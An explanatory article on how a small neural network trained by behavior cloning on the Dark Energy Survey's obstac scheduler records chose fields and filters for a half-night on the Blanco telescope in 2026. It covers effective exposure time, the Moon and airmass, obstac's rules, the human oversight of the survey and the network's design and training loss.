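# How an AI system scheduled observations on the Blanco telescope in 2026

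## What did the AI decide at the Blanco telescope, and what makes the choice hard?

On 24 June 2026 a neural network scheduled observations on the Víctor M. Blanco 4-meter Telescope for the second half of the night. The telescope stands on Cerro Tololo, a mountain in northern Chile, and belongs to the U.S. National Science Foundation (NSF). From shortly before one in the morning until six, local time, the network chose each patch of sky to observe and which colored filter to put in front of the camera. *From Historical Schedules to On-Sky Control* (Hur, Drlica-Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports 149 exposures from that period.

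The network is small, with three layers, and its only task is to score each combination of sky position and filter. Its inputs are numbers that describe the telescope and the sky, such as the position of the Moon and the blur in recent images. The telescope then goes to the highest-scoring target on a list of candidate fields. The network does not include a language model. Training took about half an hour on one graphics processor.

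Alex Drlica-Wagner, an astronomer at Fermilab and the University of Chicago, led the project with Aravindan Vijayaraghavan, a computer scientist at Northwestern University. Their teams work together in the SkAI Institute (pronounced "sky"). Northwestern leads the institute, and the NSF and the Simons Foundation fund it. Three people put the system on the telescope: Rachel Hur, a Ph.D. student at Chicago and the paper's first author; Paul Chichura, a SkAI postdoc; and Guillermo Damke of NOIRLab, the NSF organization that runs the observatory.

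The first public account was Northwestern University's news release *First AI-driven telescope goes stargazing*, published in July 2026. The University of Chicago published an adapted version under the same title on 5 August, and the technical paper by Hur and colleagues came out in November. Both universities report two successful observing runs over the northern spring and summer, and present them as a first for a national facility. The paper, however, covers only the June half-night, so every published measurement of the system on the real sky comes from those five hours.

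The network's training data came from the Dark Energy Survey, which mapped about an eighth of the sky with the Blanco between 2013 and 2019. A rule-based program called obstac had chosen the survey's observations. Universe Today simplified this in August when it said the model had checked its guesses against what humans did.

Astronomers use an AI to schedule observations partly because telescope time is scarce. According to NOIRLab's *Proposal Statistics by Telescope* (2026), astronomers submitted 20 proposals for the Blanco for the first semester of 2026, requesting 60.05 nights. NOIRLab gave these new requests 28.65 nights, a little less than half, and had already promised another 33 to earlier ones. "You cannot re-run the lost night," Hur said in the University of Chicago release. Anyone who wastes an hour may wait months for another.

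### Fields, filters and exposures

The Blanco carries the Dark Energy Camera, a 570-megapixel instrument that photographs about 3 square degrees of sky at once, roughly fifteen times the area of the full Moon. That is a very large view for a telescope of this size, but a tiny part of the whole sky. To map a larger region, astronomers cover it with a grid of camera-sized patches, called fields, and photograph them one by one. The Dark Energy Survey had about 1,700 fields.

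An exposure is a single image, made with the shutter open for a set time, usually 90 seconds in the Dark Energy Survey. The camera then takes close to half a minute to read out its detectors, so each exposure uses about two minutes of the night.

Before each exposure, a mechanism puts a filter in the light path. Each filter is a piece of colored glass that lets through one band of wavelengths, and the survey used five. The g filter passes blue-green light, r passes red, and i, z and Y pass progressively longer near-infrared wavelengths. Astronomers want to observe the same galaxy in several bands because they can estimate its distance by comparing its brightness across them.

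*Dark Energy Survey's Observation Strategy, Tactics, and Exposure Scheduler* (Neilsen, Annis and colleagues, 2019) describes a plan for ten passes over the whole region in each of five filters, or roughly 80,000 exposures. At two minutes each, about 300 exposures fit in a clear ten-hour night, so a person or program has to choose the next field and filter about 300 times a night.

### What one exposure is worth

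Two 90-second images of the same field through the same filter can differ several-fold in how much they show, mostly because of three properties of the sky.

Seeing is the blurring of star images by turbulent air. Astronomers measure it as the full width at half maximum (FWHM), which is the width of a star's image at half its peak brightness, in arcseconds (1/3600 of a degree). Transmission is the fraction of starlight that gets through the air and any cloud. Sky brightness is the glow of the sky, against which the camera has to detect faint galaxies.

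The survey team combined all three in one number, t_eff, the effective exposure time factor:

t_eff = η² × (0.9″ / FWHM)² × (b_dark / b)

Here η is the transmission, b is the actual sky brightness, and b_dark is the brightness of a typical moonless sky straight overhead. In nominal conditions, meaning clear air, a dark sky and 0.9 arcseconds of blur, t_eff is 1. It is a multiplier rather than a time, despite its name, so a 90-second exposure with a t_eff of 0.5 reaches as deep as a 45-second exposure would in nominal conditions.

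The squares in the formula come from how a star's signal and the noise depend on observing conditions. The signal is proportional to η and to the exposure time t. The noise comes mainly from the sky behind the star, and it grows as the square root of the sky light that falls within the star's blurred image. That light is proportional to b, to t, and to the area of the blur, which is proportional to FWHM². The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore proportional to η × t / √(b × FWHM² × t), and the time needed to reach a fixed ratio is proportional to b × FWHM² / η². The inverse of that time, scaled to equal 1 in nominal conditions, is t_eff.

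If the seeing worsens to 1.2 arcseconds while the air stays clear and the sky dark, t_eff is (0.9 / 1.2)², or 0.56. If the sky is also twice as bright as it should be, t_eff halves to 0.28. A 90-second exposure is then equivalent to about 25 seconds in good conditions, and the survey would need between three and four such exposures to match one good one. t_eff can also exceed 1, and on a night of excellent seeing, say 0.8 arcseconds, it rises to 1.27.

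Cloud reduces t_eff especially sharply because t_eff depends on the square of transmission. A thin layer that blocks 30 percent of the light leaves a t_eff of 0.49, and one that blocks half leaves 0.25.

The factor can also be added across exposures. With equal shutter times, two exposures of a field at 0.5 count as much as one at 1.0, so an astronomer can total the t_eff of every visit to a field to find how deep the combined image goes. Hur and colleagues use it as their main measure of the network's choices, but they warn that it leaves out things such as how evenly a schedule covers the sky and how well it balances the filters.

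### The Moon picks the filter

The Moon is the biggest factor in choosing a filter, and it is completely predictable, but the seeing (how much the atmosphere blurs the image) can't be reliably predicted.

Air molecules scatter short wavelengths far more strongly than long ones, which is why the daytime sky is blue. This effect, called Rayleigh scattering, is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the wavelength. Light in the z filter has nearly twice the wavelength of light in the g filter, so air molecules scatter it less than a tenth as much. At night the same process spreads moonlight over the whole sky, which degrades g exposures even when the telescope points well away from the Moon. At the red end, dust and droplets cause most of the scattering. They scatter light mainly forward, so the glare stays close to the Moon.

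At La Palma, in the Canary Islands, a full Moon brightens the sky by about 4 magnitudes in blue and green light and by about 2 in the near-infrared I band, according to the Nordic Optical Telescope's *Sky Brightness Information*. Each magnitude is a factor of about 2.5 in brightness, so the sky becomes about 40 times brighter in blue and green and about 6 times brighter in the near-infrared. By the formula, a 90-second exposure under a full Moon therefore counts for about two seconds in the blue and about 14 in the near-infrared. Even a half-lit Moon brightens the sky by about one magnitude in the blue, which cuts t_eff to 0.4.

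The Dark Energy Survey's images from Chile follow the same pattern as at La Palma. Neilsen and colleagues found that observing in the g and r filters was generally futile when the Moon was above the horizon. In z and Y, the Moon did little harm unless it was close to full or close to the target. The survey also kept at least 30 degrees away from the Moon in every filter, because the background in images taken closer to it brightens from one side to the other, which makes the data hard to process.

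### Low targets

A field's height above the horizon also matters. Astronomers express it as airmass, the amount of air the light crosses compared with the path straight up. Airmass is 1 directly overhead and 2 at 60 degrees from overhead, and it rises steeply from there to the horizon.

Images get blurrier when the telescope looks through more air. In the standard model of turbulence, the width of the blur, called the seeing, grows as airmass to the power 3/5. Pointing about 44 degrees from overhead raises the airmass from 1 to 1.4 and makes the blur 1.22 times wider. Because t_eff is inversely proportional to the square of that width, the change in pointing alone cuts it to 0.67 of its value overhead.

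That calculation is a little too harsh in one respect and much too lenient in another. Part of the blur comes from the telescope and camera, about 0.45 arcseconds in the Dark Energy Survey's model, and this part doesn't grow with airmass. But a slanting line of sight also passes through more of the faintly glowing upper atmosphere, which raises the sky brightness, and through more air that absorbs starlight. Neilsen and colleagues give formulas for each effect. Applied to a night with 0.9 arcseconds of total blur overhead, they give the right-hand column here:

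| Airmass | Angle from overhead | t_eff, atmospheric seeing only | t_eff, all effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 34° | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 1.4 | 44° | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 60° | 0.44 | 0.23 |

A field at airmass 1.4 takes about twice as long to observe as the same field overhead. The Dark Energy Survey set 1.4 as the limit for its wide map, although the telescope can point lower in the sky.

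### The price of a long move

The telescope takes time to move between fields, so working out t_eff for every field and filter and always choosing the highest may not be the best policy.

A slew is the telescope's move from one pointing to the next. The Blanco can move up to about 4 degrees while the camera reads out the previous image, so a slew to a neighboring field usually adds little or no time. Hur and colleagues put the longest slew, a swing of 100 degrees, at around four minutes, which is almost enough time for two more exposures.

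Suppose the telescope is observing a region where t_eff is 0.6, and a better region, at 1.0, is four minutes away. Moving delays the next exposure by three and a half minutes, in which the telescope could have accumulated about 1.05 of t_eff by staying. Each exposure in the better region gains 0.4, so the move is a loss if only the next exposure counts, but it makes up for the delay after about nine minutes. The telescope should move if the better region will stay good for two hours, but not if clouds are about to arrive there.

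Small moves can also cause problems. The sky turns by half a degree during a two-minute exposure, and the telescope follows its field westward to keep the stars sharp. A scheduler that always takes the nearest unfinished field will therefore tend to drift west with the sky. Each move is quick and seems sensible, but the fields get lower, the airmass rises, and t_eff falls. Neilsen and colleagues noticed that considering only slew length pushed the telescope toward the edge of its permitted window, so they added a slight bias toward moves of half a degree to the east.

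### The best exposure and the best season

The decisions get harder over months than over minutes.

The telescope can observe a given field for only part of the night. From Cerro Tololo, a field that passes straight overhead stays below airmass 1.4 for nearly seven hours, while one on the celestial equator, near the northern edge of the Dark Energy Survey's map, does so for about four and a half. These windows shift because the stars rise four minutes earlier each day, or two hours earlier each month. A field that is high at nightfall one month is well down in the west at nightfall the next. Eventually its whole window falls in daylight, and the telescope can't observe it until the following year.

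A scheduler might have to choose, just after dusk, between two fields that both pass overhead at some point. The eastern field is overhead now, with a t_eff of 1.0, and the western one has sunk to airmass 1.4, where its t_eff is 0.5. There is time to observe one field tonight and one at the same hour a month from now. If the scheduler picks the best image available tonight, it observes the eastern field. A month later the western field is at an airmass of nearly 3, too low to use, so the second slot is wasted. The total t_eff is 1.0, and the western field is missing from the map. If the scheduler observes the western field first, it gets 0.5 tonight and about 0.8 next month from the eastern field, which will then be two hours past its highest point. The total is 1.3, and both fields are done.

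The real survey faced this problem with thousands of exposures. Its season ran from August to February. The middle of the map had more fields than there was time to observe, while the end of the season had time to spare, when mostly the eastern part was still in view. Neilsen and colleagues explain that if the telescope had always pointed at whatever was highest in the sky, it would have made rapid progress on the eastern edge in October and November. By the last weeks, much of that edge would have been complete, and the unfinished fields in the middle would have been out of reach.

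Always favoring the western fields can also waste telescope time. Early in the season, only the western edge of the map is up in the first hours of the night. If the telescope also observes those fields later in the night and the weather stays good, it can finish them weeks too soon and then have nothing to observe at the start of each evening.

A scheduler has to save dark hours for the g and r filters, because z exposures are still usable in moonlight and g exposures aren't. But t_eff on its own gives no reason to do this, since a z exposure, like any other, is better under a dark sky. The Moon was up for about half of the Dark Energy Survey's hours. A scheduler that used the dark hours freely for z would have ended up with good infrared images and no way to complete the other colors.

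Even coverage also matters, because each repeat visit to a field adds less depth than the last. The faintest object a survey can detect in a field depends on the logarithm of the total t_eff there. A second equal exposure pushes the limit about 0.38 magnitudes fainter, while the tenth adds less than 0.06. An hour in a neglected field is therefore usually worth far more than another hour in a deep one, even if the deep one is overhead in perfect conditions. Spreading out the exposures also helps the science because, according to Neilsen and colleagues, the number of galaxies a survey detects rises faster with the area it covers than with depth.

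The schedule can't all be worked out in advance because observing conditions change unpredictably. When Neilsen and colleagues compared pairs of images taken through the same filter no more than ten minutes apart, the blur often differed by more than the change in airmass could explain. Conditions are even harder to predict over years. The team had simulated its survey using about four decades of weather records, but the third season opened with ten consecutive lost nights, including a blizzard, and became the worst in the site's recorded history. The wide map fell about half a year behind, and the team had to request 52 extra nights in a sixth season.

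Planning the observations would be hard even with perfect foresight. Hur and colleagues compare it to the traveling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a list of cities. Just twenty fields can be observed in more than two billion billion different orders. The traveling salesman problem is NP-hard, which means that if a method could solve every case exactly in a time that grew only as a fixed power of the number of cities, a vast family of other hard problems could be solved similarly fast. Nobody has found such a method. Scheduling a telescope is more complicated still, because its targets rise and set, their value changes with the Moon and the atmosphere, and each exposure changes which ones are still worth observing.

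Observatories therefore settle for good schedules rather than perfect ones. Astronomers write rules of thumb, such as a limit on airmass or a preferred filter when the Moon is down, test them in simulation, and adjust them when they send the telescope to a poor target. The Dark Energy Survey's scientists kept adjusting their rules throughout the survey.

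## Whose decisions did the AI learn from?

The AI learned mainly from the choices of another program, though the public accounts suggest it learned from astronomers. Hur and colleagues write that obstac, the Dark Energy Survey's rule-based scheduler, generated and executed the schedules in the training data. That makes obstac the "expert," the machine-learning term for the source of the decisions that a model copies. In the University of Chicago release, however, Drlica-Wagner says the team had the model predict the next observation and compared its prediction with "what astronomers actually did." Thompson (2026), in *The Telescope That Points Itself*, contrasts those actions with the astronomers' rules and reports that the model learned from the actions.

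Astronomers were at the telescope every night of the survey, but they rarely picked the fields. According to Neilsen and colleagues, their usual instruction was to "turn on obstac and let it run the whole night." An observer pressed a button labeled "enable auto," and the program then added an exposure to the camera's queue each time the camera took one off. The team also prepared a backup script for each night, but obstac never failed.

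*The Dark Energy Survey and Operations*, by Diehl, Neilsen and colleagues, describes how the survey staffed its first three seasons. One observer ran the camera and dealt with alarms, another checked the images, and a run manager led the team. Students and postdocs who had never observed before often ran the camera, which they could do because they didn't have to decide where to point the telescope.

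The AI's developers know this. Eric Neilsen, the lead author of the 2019 report on obstac, and Drlica-Wagner, a co-author, also co-wrote the 2026 paper. Astronomers wrote obstac's rules and kept changing them, so "what astronomers did" is indirectly true. But the distinction matters for Drlica-Wagner's judgment, in the same release, that the system is "comparable to a human's ability," because the paper compares the network with obstac and two very simple programs, not with a person choosing fields by hand.

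### Six years of data, not 13

The Dark Energy Survey ran from 31 August 2013 to 9 January 2019, according to *The Dark Energy Survey and Operations*, a report on the final season by Diehl, Yanny and colleagues. Hur and colleagues describe their data as six years of observations. But a caption in the Chicago release says the system trained on 13 years of data from the survey, and Northwestern's original release gives the same figure twice. Neither university explains the figure, which may come from the 13 years between the start of the survey and the AI's first night on the telescope.

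Sources also differ on the number of nights. Hur and colleagues count 758, as does Nordita's *Dark Energy Survey scientists release new analysis of how the universe expands*, while Neilsen and colleagues give 577. The smaller number is in full-night equivalents, made up of five seasons of 105 and one of 52. The larger number counts dates, including many on which the survey had only half the night.

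Hur and colleagues removed the nights on which the survey observed only supernova fields, which left 689 nights and 80,219 recorded choices, or about 116 a night. A long clear night has room for 300, but half-nights, clouds and time spent on supernovae lowered the average. They trained the network on 553 of these nights, with 63,824 choices, and kept the rest for checking it.

### Two surveys on one telescope

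The Dark Energy Survey was two surveys that shared the camera. The wide survey mapped galaxies over 5,000 square degrees. The other repeatedly observed ten fields to look for exploding stars called type Ia supernovae. Astronomers can work out the true brightness of a type Ia supernova and compare it with how bright it looks to find its distance.

The team planned ten passes over the wide survey's map and called each one a tiling. They shifted each tiling by a good part of the camera's view, so that a given galaxy would land on a different part of the detector each time. The team first meant to complete two tilings of the whole map each year. But two tilings would have left gaps and made the first year's data hard to calibrate, so in the first season the survey attempted four tilings on about 2,000 square degrees. The second season was for the rest of the map, and in each later season the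 team released two more tilings to obstac. The sixth season was for finishing what bad weather had delayed.

Supernovae brighten and fade over a couple of months, so the camera had to return to each supernova field about once a week. For eight of the fields, each visit was a fixed sequence of exposures that took about 20 minutes. The other two fields got deeper images, with a separate sequence for each filter, ranging from 14 minutes in g to 67 in z. This made 16 sequences in total.

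Before obstac could choose a field for the wide survey, it had to decide which survey to work on. For the first five seasons it used three rules:

1. If the camera could observe a supernova sequence that was more than seven days old, obstac chose the oldest one.
2. If every observable sequence was four days old or less, it chose the wide survey.
3. In between, the seeing decided. If the predicted blur overhead in the i filter was worse than 1.1 arcseconds, obstac chose the oldest supernova sequence, and otherwise the wide survey.

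(Diehl, Neilsen and colleagues show a simplified version with limits of six and three nights.)

The third rule gave the hours with the sharpest images to the wide survey, which needed them more than the supernova observations did. The wide survey was partly meant to measure weak lensing, the slight distortion of galaxy shapes by the gravity of matter in front of them. Blur can hide a galaxy's shape even in a deep image, but a supernova's brightness is easier to measure through some blur.

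The rules worked less well after a run of cloudy nights. By then all the supernova sequences were overdue, so they took up the first clear hours and left none for the wide survey. In the stormy third season, supernova observations used 35 percent of the useful observing time, up from about 30 percent in the first two seasons.

The network never had to learn this choice, since Hur and colleagues trained it only on the wide survey. But for five seasons obstac assigned much of the time with poor seeing to supernovae, so the network had fewer examples of how to run a wide survey in those conditions.

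### How obstac chose a field

For the wide survey, obstac first discarded exposures already complete or in the queue. It also dropped fields at an airmass above 1.4, within 30 degrees of the Moon, or where the sky was more than one magnitude brighter than full darkness. If the camera had already observed an overlapping field in the same filter that night, obstac waited for another night. The survey used ten tilings to observe each galaxy in varied conditions.

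Then it narrowed down the remaining exposures in nine steps. The team adjusted the details many times, and Neilsen and colleagues give this version as an example:

1. Lower the airmass limit if the seeing is poor, and keep the fields within it.
2. Keep exposures whose predicted t_eff is above a minimum. In good seeing, this was 0.5 for g, r, i and z, and 0.3 for Y.
3. If the Moon is down, keep exposures in g, r and i, if there are any.
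4. Keep the fields in the highest-priority part of the map.
5. At early sidereal times (sidereal time is a clock set by the stars instead of the Sun), keep the one-hour group of fields closest to their highest point in the sky. At later sidereal times, keep the one-hour group that will sink to airmass 1.4 first.
6. Keep fields that the telescope can reach with a slew of 4 degrees or less, if there are any.
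7. Keep the lowest-numbered tiling.
8. Keep fields within 35 degrees, if there are any.
9. If the telescope was pointing north of declination −40° (declination is latitude on the sky), take the northernmost field left. Otherwise take the southernmost.

Step 1 uses the rule that blur grows as airmass to the power 3/5. Turned around, it gives

maximum airmass = (allowed blur / predicted blur overhead)^(5/3)

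and obstac kept the result between 1.1 and 1.4. If the team allowed 1.3 arcseconds and the program predicted 1.2 overhead, the limit was 1.14, which kept the telescope within 29 degrees of straight up. On a sharper night it could go lower.

To predict the blur, obstac used measurements from recent exposures. It converted them to a scale on which zero was typical for the month, then added 0.8 times the latest value to 0.14 times the value from five minutes earlier. Because those weights add up to 0.94, less than one, the forecast always drifted back toward normal. The program had no live information about clouds.

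In step 5, obstac preferred fields that were about to set, which was how it dealt with the seasonal problem of saving the right fields for later. If it had always taken the first field to set, the telescope would have swung back and forth between north and south and wasted time on long slews. Because it chose from a one-hour group instead, it could usually find a field close by.

Step 6 favored slews short enough to add no time. Together, steps 5 and 6 moved the telescope from west to east across the map in trails. When a trail ran out and a long slew was unavoidable, steps 8 and 9 favored a nearby field or, failing that, one at the northern or southern edge. This left any holes in the middle of the map, where fields stay high in the sky for longer and are easier to fill in later.

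Obstac also had looser settings for bad conditions. In poor seeing, the minimum t_eff fell to 0.3, or 0.2 for Y. If the blur was worse than about 1.4 arcseconds, obstac took only g and Y exposures, which the survey didn't use to measure galaxy shapes. If that left nothing to observe, it removed the minimum altogether. After that, it tried exposures from tilings planned for future years, then a supernova sequence, and finally any field near overhead, even a finished one.

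### One decision, step by step

Suppose it is around midnight in early December of the fourth season, with the Moon down. The predicted seeing overhead is 1.0 arcsecond, within the team's limit of 1.2. The oldest supernova sequence in view is five days old, so its age alone doesn't determine the choice, but the seeing is better than 1.1 arcseconds, so obstac chooses the wide survey. The sidereal time is late enough that the program favors fields about to set. The telescope is pointing at declination −29°, and eight exposures are available. The example is invented, but the values of t_eff and the setting times follow from the formulas in Neilsen and colleagues.

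| Exposure | Filter | Airmass | Predicted t_eff | Minutes until airmass 1.4 | Slew | Tiling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | r | 1.38 | 0.39 | 4 | 10° | 6 | Out at step 1: over the airmass limit of 1.36 |
| B | i | 1.31 | 0.46 | 20 | 7° | 6 | Out at step 2: t_eff below 0.5 |
| C | z | 1.20 | 0.59 | 51 | 1° | 6 | Out at step 3: wrong filter for a dark sky |
| D | i | 1.24 | 0.52 | 140 | 41° | 6 | Out at step 4: low-priority southern strip |
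| E | r | 1.00 | 0.76 | 207 | 34° | 6 | Out at step 5: sets much later |
| F | i | 1.23 | 0.53 | 56 | 21° | 6 | Out at step 6: long slew |
| G | i | 1.19 | 0.57 | 55 | 1° | 7 | Out at step 7: later tiling |
| H | r | 1.20 | 0.52 | 52 | 3° | 6 | Chosen |

Only H is left after step 7, so the last two steps change nothing. If the telescope had already finished G and H, no field would have been within 4 degrees at step 6, and it would have slewed 21 degrees to F.

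The best available image was E, straight overhead, but obstac chose H, which was only about two-thirds as good. E would still be well placed three hours later, while H had less than an hour left. obstac also chose H over G, which was closer and slightly better, to finish tiling 6 before continuing with tiling 7. Someone who saw only the choice of H and didn't know the rules might think it was a mistake.

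### What people still decided

The survey's scientists set obstac's goals. A task force with members from each science group worked out the strategy, and the survey's leaders approved it. Before each season, the survey scientist simulated the months ahead with different tactics and weather. Obstac never calculated its own performance, so the survey scientist compared the results and changed the program by hand.

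Some of these changes were large. In the first season, obstac chose setting fields at all sidereal times, because the survey's nights fell late in the year for the part of the sky it had to cover. For the sixth season, the team dropped the supernova fields and with them the seeing rule. The team also had obstac complete the low-priority southern strip from north to south. Continuing to finish one tiling at a time there might have left the survey with images across a large area but too few anywhere to be useful.

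People also checked on obstac every day. At four in the afternoon before most nights, the observers and the survey's managers reviewed the quality of the latest images and a simulation of the coming night. The data team graded each exposure, and the run manager entered the grades so that obstac would repeat the bad ones. Anyone could stop obstac from taking a particular exposure by adding it to a block list. The most common reason was a star so bright that its scattered light would always spoil the image.

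The full Moon caused the most work because the survey usually stopped for five nights around it, which put the weekly supernova visits at risk. Obstac didn't look ahead in the calendar, so someone had to enter the dates on which it should catch up on all the supernova sequences before a break. This often wasn't enough in September and December, when the Moon could come close to several of the supernova fields just before or after the break and lengthen the gap between visits. The team then sometimes had to plan visits by hand, and still couldn't always avoid long gaps.

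For the wide survey, most of this human judgment reached the archive through obstac's settings, which Hur and colleagues don't include among the network's inputs. The same sky could therefore lead to one choice in the second season and another in the fifth, and the network had no direct information about the reason.

### What the archive can and can't teach

As training data, obstac's schedules have a big advantage over those of a changing group of tired people. Given the same settings and inputs, the program makes the same choice at any hour, whoever is on shift. The archive also comes from real nights, including the worst season on record at the site, and contains the measured blur, sky brightness and t_eff of the images. A network can learn patterns from it, such as the switch to g, r and i when the Moon sets, without anyone programming them.

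In some situations, obstac's choice of filter follows little pattern. Hur and colleagues note that it often used g and r interchangeably in similar conditions, and likewise z and Y. The nine steps may explain the first pair. Step 3 keeps g, r and i in one group, and the later steps depend only on a field's place in the sky and its tiling, so the choice among the three filters can depend on which nearby exposures happen to be unfinished.

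The more serious gap is that the archive contains results only for the exposures the survey took. In the invented example, it would show that the telescope observed H and what t_eff the image reached. It would not contain a measurement of E at that moment, or show whether the finished map would have been better or worse if obstac had chosen E. Researchers can estimate part of the answer, because the airmass and the Moon's position are known for every field and the seeing was measured that night. Clouds are harder to estimate because the camera measured them only where it was pointing. Hur and colleagues leave training on such alternatives to future work.

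A network that only copies the archive therefore can't distinguish obstac's good decisions from its poor ones. It also has few examples to learn from in situations that obstac avoided. The wide survey's airmass limit was 1.4 in all six seasons, so the archive has almost no examples of what to do when the telescope points lower in the sky than that limit allows.

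## How does the model choose the next exposure?

For each exposure, the network uses new inputs to score every combination of sky patch and filter. The scheduler then rules out combinations with nothing left to observe, chooses the highest-scoring one left, and picks a field inside that patch.

Neilsen and colleagues had built obstac around the same cycle, which mathematicians call a Markov decision process. The state, s, is the situation before a choice, and the action, a, is the choice, which leads to a new state. A policy maps states to actions. Obstac's policy was a tree of written rules, while Hur and colleagues use a network that gives each possible action a probability, π(a|s).

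### The inputs

The network takes numbers as input, not images. Some of the numbers describe the whole situation and are the same for every target, while the rest describe one patch of sky.

| The whole situation | Each patch of sky |
|---|---|
| Where the telescope points now, and the filter in place | Airmass |
| Positions of the Sun and Moon | Slew distance from the current pointing |
| Predicted sky brightness in each filter | Distance from the Sun and from the Moon |
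| Predicted seeing | Time until the patch sets |
| Survey progress in each filter | Fraction of the survey already completed there |

Most of these are geometry or bookkeeping. Neilsen's program skybright predicts the sky brightness in each filter. The seeing forecast uses the blur that the camera measured in exposures from the last 15 minutes. The list doesn't include cloud measurements, a weather forecast or a calendar of future nights.

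### 30,400 possible actions

Hur and colleagues give the network a fixed set of choices by dividing the sky into patches with a grid called HEALPix. Górski, Hivon and colleagues, in *HEALPix*, start with twelve patches of equal area that cover the whole sphere, then split each into smaller patches by dividing its sides into equal numbers of parts. With 32 parts to a side, the grid has 12 × 32², or 12,288, patches. Each covers 3.36 square degrees, slightly more than the camera's 3.11-square-degree field of view.

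The patch centers lie on 127 rings. Because the grid follows the local horizon, every patch on a ring is at the same height in the sky. The middle ring, with 128 patches, is exactly on the horizon. Half of the other 12,160 patches, 6,080, are above it. Each of these can be observed in five filters, which gives 30,400 possible actions.

HEALPix divides the sky into patches of equal area, each about the right size for one field. A simpler grid, with equal steps in compass direction and height above the horizon, would have crowded tiny patches around the point overhead, where the telescope gets its best images.

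The grid is fixed to the horizon, which matters more than its shape. Astronomers usually give positions in coordinates fixed to the stars, in which a patch always contains the same galaxies. If the network had learned to favor particular patches of that kind, it would have had no basis for scoring the seven-eighths of the sky that the Dark Energy Survey didn't map. A patch in horizon coordinates is a place such as "20 degrees from overhead, toward the southeast," and different stars pass through it during the night. Airmass depends on that place, not on which galaxies are there. The network can therefore score a field that the survey never observed, as long as someone adds it to the list of candidates.

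Hur and colleagues present this as a capability of the design, but they don't report separate results for fields outside the old map. Some of obstac's scheduling patterns may also work poorly for another survey. For example, obstac favors fields that are about to set. This suited the Dark Energy Survey's map and season, but a network that copied it would apply it to any list of fields.

### Scoring a patch

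Once per decision, the network condenses the description of the whole situation into 128 numbers. For each patch, it then joins the patch's own numbers to those 128 and passes the combined list through three layers to get the scores. The layers use the same weights for every patch.

Each layer of the network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers. Each hidden layer has 128 numbers. Between layers, a function called LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones to a small fraction of their size. Layer normalization rescales the numbers to a standard average and spread, which keeps training stable.

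The network needs LeakyReLU or something like it because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still just a weighted sum. Without it, poor seeing would change the score of every patch in a given filter by the same amount, so their order would stay the same. But the best order depends on the seeing. A field at airmass 1.35 may be a good choice on a sharp night, while the telescope should stay close to overhead on a blurry one. LeakyReLU puts a bend in the function, which lets the importance of airmass vary with the seeing, or the importance of the Moon's distance vary with the filter.

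Sharing the weights lets the network learn from far fewer examples. Obstac kept to airmass 1.4 or less, which left roughly 1,750 of the 6,080 patches. With five filters, that makes nearly 8,800 actions, so the 63,824 choices in the training data average only about seven per action. If every action had its own weights, the network would have to learn each one from those few examples. With shared weights, it can also learn about a patch in the southwest from a choice of a similar patch in the northeast.

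The drawback is that the network scores each patch in isolation. Its inputs include how much of the survey is complete in a patch but nothing about neighboring fields, so its scores can't reflect whether an exposure would fill a hole in the map or start a separate covered area. Hur and colleagues write that a scheduler needs this information to learn the best way to tile the sky, and they plan to add it, perhaps with a graph neural network, which passes information between neighboring points.

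### From scores to one field

A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of an action = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all actions

Before this step, the scheduler masks invalid actions so that it can't choose them. An action is invalid if its patch contains no unfinished field in the action's filter. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes the usual method, which replaces an invalid action's score with a large negative number, such as minus 100 million. The exponential of that number is practically zero, so the action's probability is too, and the probabilities of the valid actions rise so that they sum to one.

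Here is an example with four invented scores, in which the telescope has already finished the g exposures in patch 3:

| Action | Score | Probability without the mask | Probability with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1, r filter | 2.0 | 31% | 63% |
| Patch 1, i filter | 1.0 | 11% | 23% |
| Patch 2, r filter | 0.5 | 7% | 14% |
| Patch 3, g filter | 2.5 | 51% | 0% |

The mask keeps the telescope from going to patch 3 and repeating finished work, so the scheduler chooses patch 1 in the r filter instead. The mask doesn't change the relative probabilities of the valid actions. In both columns, r in patch 1 is about 2.7 times as probable as i.

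The scheduler always takes the most probable action, which matters over a whole night. Softmax doesn't change the order of the scores, so the scheduler could find that action from the scores alone, but the probabilities are needed for training.

The network scores patches of sky, but the telescope has to point at a specific field. According to Neilsen and colleagues, the survey placed about 0.32 field centers per square degree in each of its ten passes, which works out to 1.1 per patch. The passes are offset from one another, and the stars drift across the grid all night, so a patch may contain several candidates. The scheduler keeps those that still need the chosen filter. It then fits a smooth surface to the network's scores at the patch centers, using radial basis function interpolation from the SciPy software library, and picks the remaining field where the surface is highest. A field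 near the edge of its patch can therefore rank higher or lower depending on the neighboring patch's score.

### Learning to copy obstac

The network starts with arbitrary weights, so its first scores are meaningless. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities match what obstac did. This is behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe it as a way to reduce a problem about sequences of decisions to ordinary prediction. The data are recorded situations and the expert's action in each, without rewards, and the expert doesn't have to be the best possible.

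Learning from demonstrations is attractive because, as Foster and colleagues explain, people often find it easier to demonstrate a task than to write down a formula for doing it well. In survey scheduling, for example, a formula would have to weigh a mediocre image of a setting field against a better image of one that can wait a month. The Dark Energy Survey already had six years of demonstrations.

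To measure how badly the network predicts, Hur and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −(1/N) × sum of ln π(aᵢ|sᵢ)

Here N is the number of recorded choices, sᵢ is the situation at choice i, and aᵢ is the action that obstac took. The formula uses only the probability that the network gives to obstac's action. If that probability is 1, the choice adds nothing to the loss, and as it falls toward zero, the amount added grows without limit. A network that spread its probability evenly over all 30,400 actions would have a loss of 10.3.

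Suppose that in the example above, obstac had taken patch 1 in the i filter. The network gave that action a probability of 23 percent, so the loss is −ln 0.23, or 1.47. If obstac had instead taken the most probable action, at 63 percent, the loss would have been 0.46.

The loss also determines how the scores should change. The score of the action that obstac took should rise in proportion to 1 minus its probability, here 0.77. The scores of the other valid actions should fall in proportion to their own probabilities, 0.63 and 0.14. If the training program could change the scores by exactly those amounts, they would become 1.37 for r in patch 1, 1.77 for i in patch 1 and 0.36 for patch 2. The probability of obstac's choice would rise to 52 percent, and the loss would drop to 0.65.

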